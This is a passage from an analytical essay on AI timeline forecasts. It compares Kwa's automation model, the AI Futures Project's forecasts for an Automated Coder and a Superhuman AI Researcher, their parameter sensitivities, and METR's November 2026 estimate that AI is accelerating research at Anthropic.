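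The published median comes from many runs, with every parameter drawn at random in each. Kwa's note for METR gives it as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another, a small difference compared with the effect of the slope. Kwa also fixed one parameter at a time and let the others vary. The median stays before 2036 unless 1/v is above 3.6, and setting β, the exponent for diminishing returns, to 0.9 moves it only to 2034. The other parameters have modest effects. The weight of labour relative to compute matters little because automation makes effective labour grow fast and compute also grows fast.

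At 1/v = 3.6, the hand formula gives early 2033, about three years before the simulated median, compared with a gap of about a year in the middle of the range. Slow trajectories are delayed both because they need more growth in effective compute and because some of that growth must happen in the 2030s, when compute and staff grow more slowly. The same thing happens in the AI Futures Model. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the forecast, one of the AI Futures Project's modellers replied that it should on average, but that evidence for later dates could widen it, partly because inputs grow more slowly in later years.

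### How confident the small model should be

Kwa wrote that "any reasonable timelines model" will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Lifland replied that Kwa's model seemed to assign an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040. The statements are compatible if Kwa meant each model's central prediction, since Lifland objected to how little probability Kwa's model leaves for later dates.

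That objection holds at the extremes of the parameter ranges. With 1/v at 4.2, β at 1 and everything else in the middle of its range, the equations still reach 99% automation in about 2042 (calculated). Kwa's simulations almost never combine values that extreme. He draws each parameter independently from a triangular distribution. If the distributions are symmetric, 1/v exceeds 3.6 in 10% of runs, β exceeds 0.9 in 4%, and both happen in about one run in 250. David Rein's narrower range for 1/v, which starts at 2.1, would raise the share of runs with 1/v above 3.6 from 10% to 16%.

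So the model's confidence comes mostly from what it holds fixed, such as the logistic shape and the compute projection. Changing the shape alone could add years. In the earlier example, where a tenth of research tasks have a midpoint a million times higher, going from 37.5% to 99% takes 8.3 years at 13-fold growth a year, compared with 5.7 years for the single logistic (calculated). No draw of Kwa's parameters includes that possibility.

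Kwa agreed that his overall views were more uncertain than the model. He had no well-considered probabilities and thought he might need to build other simple models for cases where automation takes a long time. He put little weight on the exact date because he had not thought much about the parameter values.

His claim about 2036 also allows broad exceptions. He uses "wall" to mean something like slower growth in compute and staff from about 2030, no new architectures, and companies finding no new ways to improve performance by spending resources. His baseline already includes the first of these. The other two are ordinary ways for software progress to fall short, and anyone who saw a later date could blame them. The claim was reasonable as a statement about medians in February, when the AI Futures Project's medians for the Automated Coder were also before 2036, but it gives no reason to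 dismiss the chance of a much later date.

### What moves the Automated Coder

In the AI Futures Model's time-horizon method, the forecast date depends mainly on the growth factor g, the current doubling time and the horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kwa's note for METR gives the widest published effect, and Kokotajlo tried other settings in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post. The last row comes from the AI Futures Project's April update and includes the effect of newer data.

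| Change | Date of the Automated Coder | Other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| g varied, in Kwa's account | 2028 to 2049 | Not stated |
| g set to 1 by a reader of the December model | 2042 | Website defaults |
| g set to 1 by Kokotajlo | 2034, five years later than before | Kokotajlo's |
| g set to 1 and doubling time cut to about 4 months | 2030 | Kokotajlo's |
| Doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4, requirement from 3 years to 1 | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Kokotajlo's |

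With an exponential trend, the date could be 2030, 2034, 2042 or 2049. Much of the gap between Kokotajlo's date and the reader's comes from the required horizon, which was 3 years in Kokotajlo's settings and about 130 years in the website's defaults. Kwa also associated his date, 2049, with g = 1, so something other than g must explain why it is seven years later than the reader's.

A simple extrapolation shows the effect of each assumption separately. It starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 80% time horizon of 27 minutes in November 2025, assumes a work-year of 2,000 hours, and leaves out AI's contribution to research and any slowdown in inputs. All forecast dates here are calculated.

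| Required horizon | Doubling time at the start | g = 1 | g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 months | December 2029 | April 2028 |
| 1 year | 5.5 months | June 2031 | March 2029 |
| 3 years | 4 months | June 2030 | June 2028 |
| 3 years | 5.5 months | March 2032 | May 2029 |
| 125 years | 4 months | April 2032 | October 2028 |
| 125 years | 5.5 months | August 2034 | November 2029 |

Raising the requirement from 1 year to 125 years delays the forecast date by six to eight months when g is 0.9 and by more than two years when g is 1.

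The extrapolation comes close to Kokotajlo's results with the full model but departs from the full model at later dates. Assuming exponential growth, a three-year requirement and a four-month doubling time give June 2030, and he reported 2030. A 125-year requirement and a 5.5-month doubling time give 2034, while the reader got 2042 with the full model. Slower growth in compute and staff probably explains most of the eight-year difference, because it makes a trend that is exponential in effective compute slower than exponential in calendar time. A forecaster who sets g to 1 is therefore also relying heavily on the model's projection of chip spending and hiring in the late 2030s.

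### The forecasts from April 2025 to August 2026

The table lists the published medians. The milestones vary, so the dates are not strictly comparable. A superhuman coder is somewhat harder to reach than an Automated Coder, and a Superhuman AI Researcher comes later than either.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | Model December 2028, own view 2030 |
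| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Model late 2030, own view mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors' median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of them, explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. They kept 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing the scenario would have been annoying. The others' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The forecasting company FutureSearch helped write the timelines forecast behind the scenario. Its own *ai 2027* says the company put significant probability on superhuman coders arriving soon, but less than the AI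 Futures team did.

By December 2025, the equations in the AI Futures Project's model had changed more than the evidence had. The project compared the old and new models using Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth in both. The forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point. The old model didn't properly account for diminishing returns, so AI that doubled research output would have doubled the growth rate of software efficiency forever. It also overestimated how much AIs less capable than a superhuman coder would speed up research, and a bug caused half of that overestimate. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added another year, and counting compute for experiments as an input added one more.

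The remaining year came from new parameter estimates. Only 0.6 years of the whole shift reflected AI progress itself, as the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than the old median parameters implied.

Lifland then set his own forecast for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages, which the model leaves out. His 10th percentile was mid-2027 and his 90th was 2085, compared with 2062 for the model's 90th. Kokotajlo's intuition favored earlier dates than the model's, but he mostly deferred to the model. He kept its median and widened the distribution in both directions, giving a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI (artificial general intelligence) in 2050.

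Measurements caused the next shift. In April the AI Futures Project switched to METR's new task suite, added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the extrapolation above, at g = 0.9, the faster doubling time brings his date forward by eleven months and the lower requirement by only two. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. (His December post had put it at mid-2032.)

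Apart from differences in their parameters, Lifland attributes most of the gap between his overall views and Kokotajlo's to "a pure vibes-level difference", as quoted by the AI Futures Project. When Kokotajlo extrapolated the progress of coding agents, he felt that an Automated Coder would arrive in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer. Their adjusted dates are therefore not strictly results of the model.

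In August, Lifland and colleagues reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence after adding the uplift and revenue anchors. Kokotajlo accepted the output, which put the Automated Coder one month earlier with slightly less uncertainty. Lifland again moved the dates later, for the same reasons as in December. Brendan Halstead thought the output was overconfident and reduced the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

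The AI Futures Project also clarified that, from August on, its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documentation had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, though some of the forecasters had been assuming the opposite. A forecast of what will actually happen would need to include the chance of a pause or regulation, which would move the median later. Comparisons between August and earlier dates are slightly unreliable because the forecasters had not all used the same assumption before then.

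### Three anchors with similar dates

Kokotajlo took the agreement between the three anchors as a reason for more confidence in the date. Two hand calculations reproduce part of that agreement. His three uplift parameters give 21 months from mid-August 2026, or May 2028. Extrapolating from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about four hours in April 2026 to a required horizon of one year, with a four-month doubling time and g = 0.9, gives April 2028.

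Small changes to either set of inputs would have made the two methods disagree. The first method gives February 2030 if the uplift doubling time is 10 months instead of 5. The second gives April 2029 if the trend is exponential, and July 2031 if it also uses Lifland's 125-year requirement. People who know the field have defended all of these inputs.

Chance is still a poor explanation for close agreement. If three independent methods could each land anywhere in a four-year window, they would all fall within six months of one another only about 4% of the time (calculated). But a shared belief about when the Automated Coder will arrive explains the match as well as accuracy does. Kokotajlo says he guessed the parameters without doing the arithmetic in his head. That rules out deliberate tuning, but someone who has thought about AI timelines for years could easily choose a doubling time that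 feels right because it fits his view of 2028.

The methods also share most of their steps. Each anchor sets only the effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives, and the same simulation, with the same projections for compute and staff, then converts that requirement into a date. Halstead pointed out that nobody had updated those projections since December, and he now expected more spending on AI infrastructure than they assume. If he is right, all three dates are too late. Comparing the dates could not have revealed the error, because they all depend on the same projections.

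Kokotajlo also cited a method based on the pace of events relative to *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the coding milestone comes 1.75 years after April 2025. If events move at a fraction p of the scenario's speed, it comes 1.75/p years after April 2025. At 75% the date is mid-2027, and at 60% it is early 2028. The AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and how they are averaged, which puts the milestone between March and October 2027.

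This method contains some outside information, since a bad scenario would have failed on the early predictions. But it assumes that events, which have so far followed the scenario at a steady fraction of its speed, will continue to do so even when AI research accelerates in the scenario. It also relies on Kokotajlo's 2025 view of the future, so it is a less independent check on his 2026 view than an outsider's forecast would be.

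### METR's November estimate

The anchors had been consistent for less than three months when METR's investigation of Anthropic made them out of date. The Indian Express reports a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and says faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR estimated more broadly that the pace of progress had doubled, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

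Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was accelerating progress 1.7-fold, a figure that probably comes from 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Applying the same formula to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.24 to 2.6 (calculated). They considered 1.7 to be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, they had scored the scenario as running behind schedule. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development, and they put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

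They used several methods, and most leave out any further acceleration from automation.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
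| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last row needs the most caution. The August forecasts had given such an acceleration less than a 4% chance. Keeping only the matching simulations treats METR's estimate as certain, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3. If METR's findings were five times as likely when the true figure was 1.7 or more as when it was lower, Bayes' rule would raise the probability from 4% to 17%. If they were twenty times as likely, it would rise to 45%. A forecaster who trusted the August model would therefore still have given slower trajectories substantial probability.

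A result the model had given less than 4% is also a reason to stop trusting the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in its parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion. If the structure is wrong, simulations from its extreme tail may not be a good guide to what comes next. When they added another measurement, requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later, because most simulations that reached 1.7 in November had been growing faster than that.

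METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but outsiders cannot fully check that share either. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR argued that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long. If AI's true share were 40%, the 1.72 speed-up would fall to 1.36 (calculated), much closer to the 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, as the blogger Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Zvi himself was not surprised by the 1.72, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

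This evidence moved Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher by about three years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default when it was only a serious possibility. He said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

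The slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's in-house horizon instead pushes the forecast dates later. Lifland would require an Automated Coder to have a horizon of a few months of real work, taken here as 500 hours. That is 10.9 doublings from Naam's figure of 16 minutes, so the horizon would have to double about every 39 days to get there by the end of 2027 (calculated). METR's benchmark horizon has never doubled that fast over a comparable period.

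The sources may conflict partly because they measure different things. METR looked at unreleased AIs inside Anthropic, while Naam relied on figures from OpenAI and Google. A research company might also speed up a great deal with AIs that can do only short tasks, if its researchers can run thousands of them at once. But a Superhuman AI Researcher has to work without human researchers, so the length of task an AI can finish unaided matters more than how much it speeds them up.

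### What a backtest could show

A backtest would fit a model to data from an earlier date and compare its predictions with what happened next. Kwa wanted one but thought it infeasible. His model is mainly about automation, and there was hardly any automation before 2025.

Running his curve backwards shows that a backtest could settle little. The table assumes a 37.5% share in January 2026 and 13-fold growth in effective compute in each of the two previous years (calculated from his formula).

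| 1/v | Share in January 2024 | Share in January 2025 | Parallel uplift in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2% | 10% | 1.11x |
| 2.85 | 9% | 20% | 1.24x |
| 4.2 | 15% | 25% | 1.33x |

These three curves reach 99% at dates more than five years apart, but their uplift values for early 2025 differ by only about 0.2. METR's randomised trial from that period measured how fast open-source developers worked, so it is weak evidence about an AI company's total research effort. Taken literally, the slowdown it found contradicts all three curves, the steepest one least. Even an ideal measurement of uplift in 2025 would test only the lower half of the curve.

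Time-horizon forecasts are easier to test. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for the end of the year had a 20th percentile of 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of 40. Extending the older trend, with its long-run doubling time, would have given a little under 20 hours. METR's estimate had already reached about 16 hours by May. The older trend's forecast would therefore have been too low, and one based on the faster trend since 2024 would have been more accurate.

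That success doesn't support the forecast date for the Automated Coder, because the required horizon is still a guess. One critic of the December model asked for some attempt to validate it against data, and noted that METR's plain exponential had held up for almost a year while the superexponential growth in the *AI 2027* model had not appeared. The faster measurements of 2026 weaken the criticism about growth, but they don't establish that growth is superexponential in effective compute.

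A reader of the AI Futures Project complained in a comment on the December post that nobody could falsify the model until an Automated Coder arrived or 2031 ended, and asked for smaller milestones with each forecaster's name attached. The August model did include a prediction of that kind, for how much AI would be speeding up progress in November 2026, but it was badly off. The two large misses so far went in opposite directions. The *AI 2027* model overestimated how much AI would accelerate research before full coding automation, and the model that corrected this seems to have underestimated it.

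Lifland's adjustments show how hard it is to learn from such a short record. His median date for the superhuman coder had been later than the *AI 2027* model's, and in December 2025 he thought this had been right. He cited that one experience when he adjusted the new model's dates to be later, in December and again in August. But the next evidence pointed toward earlier dates, and by November he expected the harder milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027.
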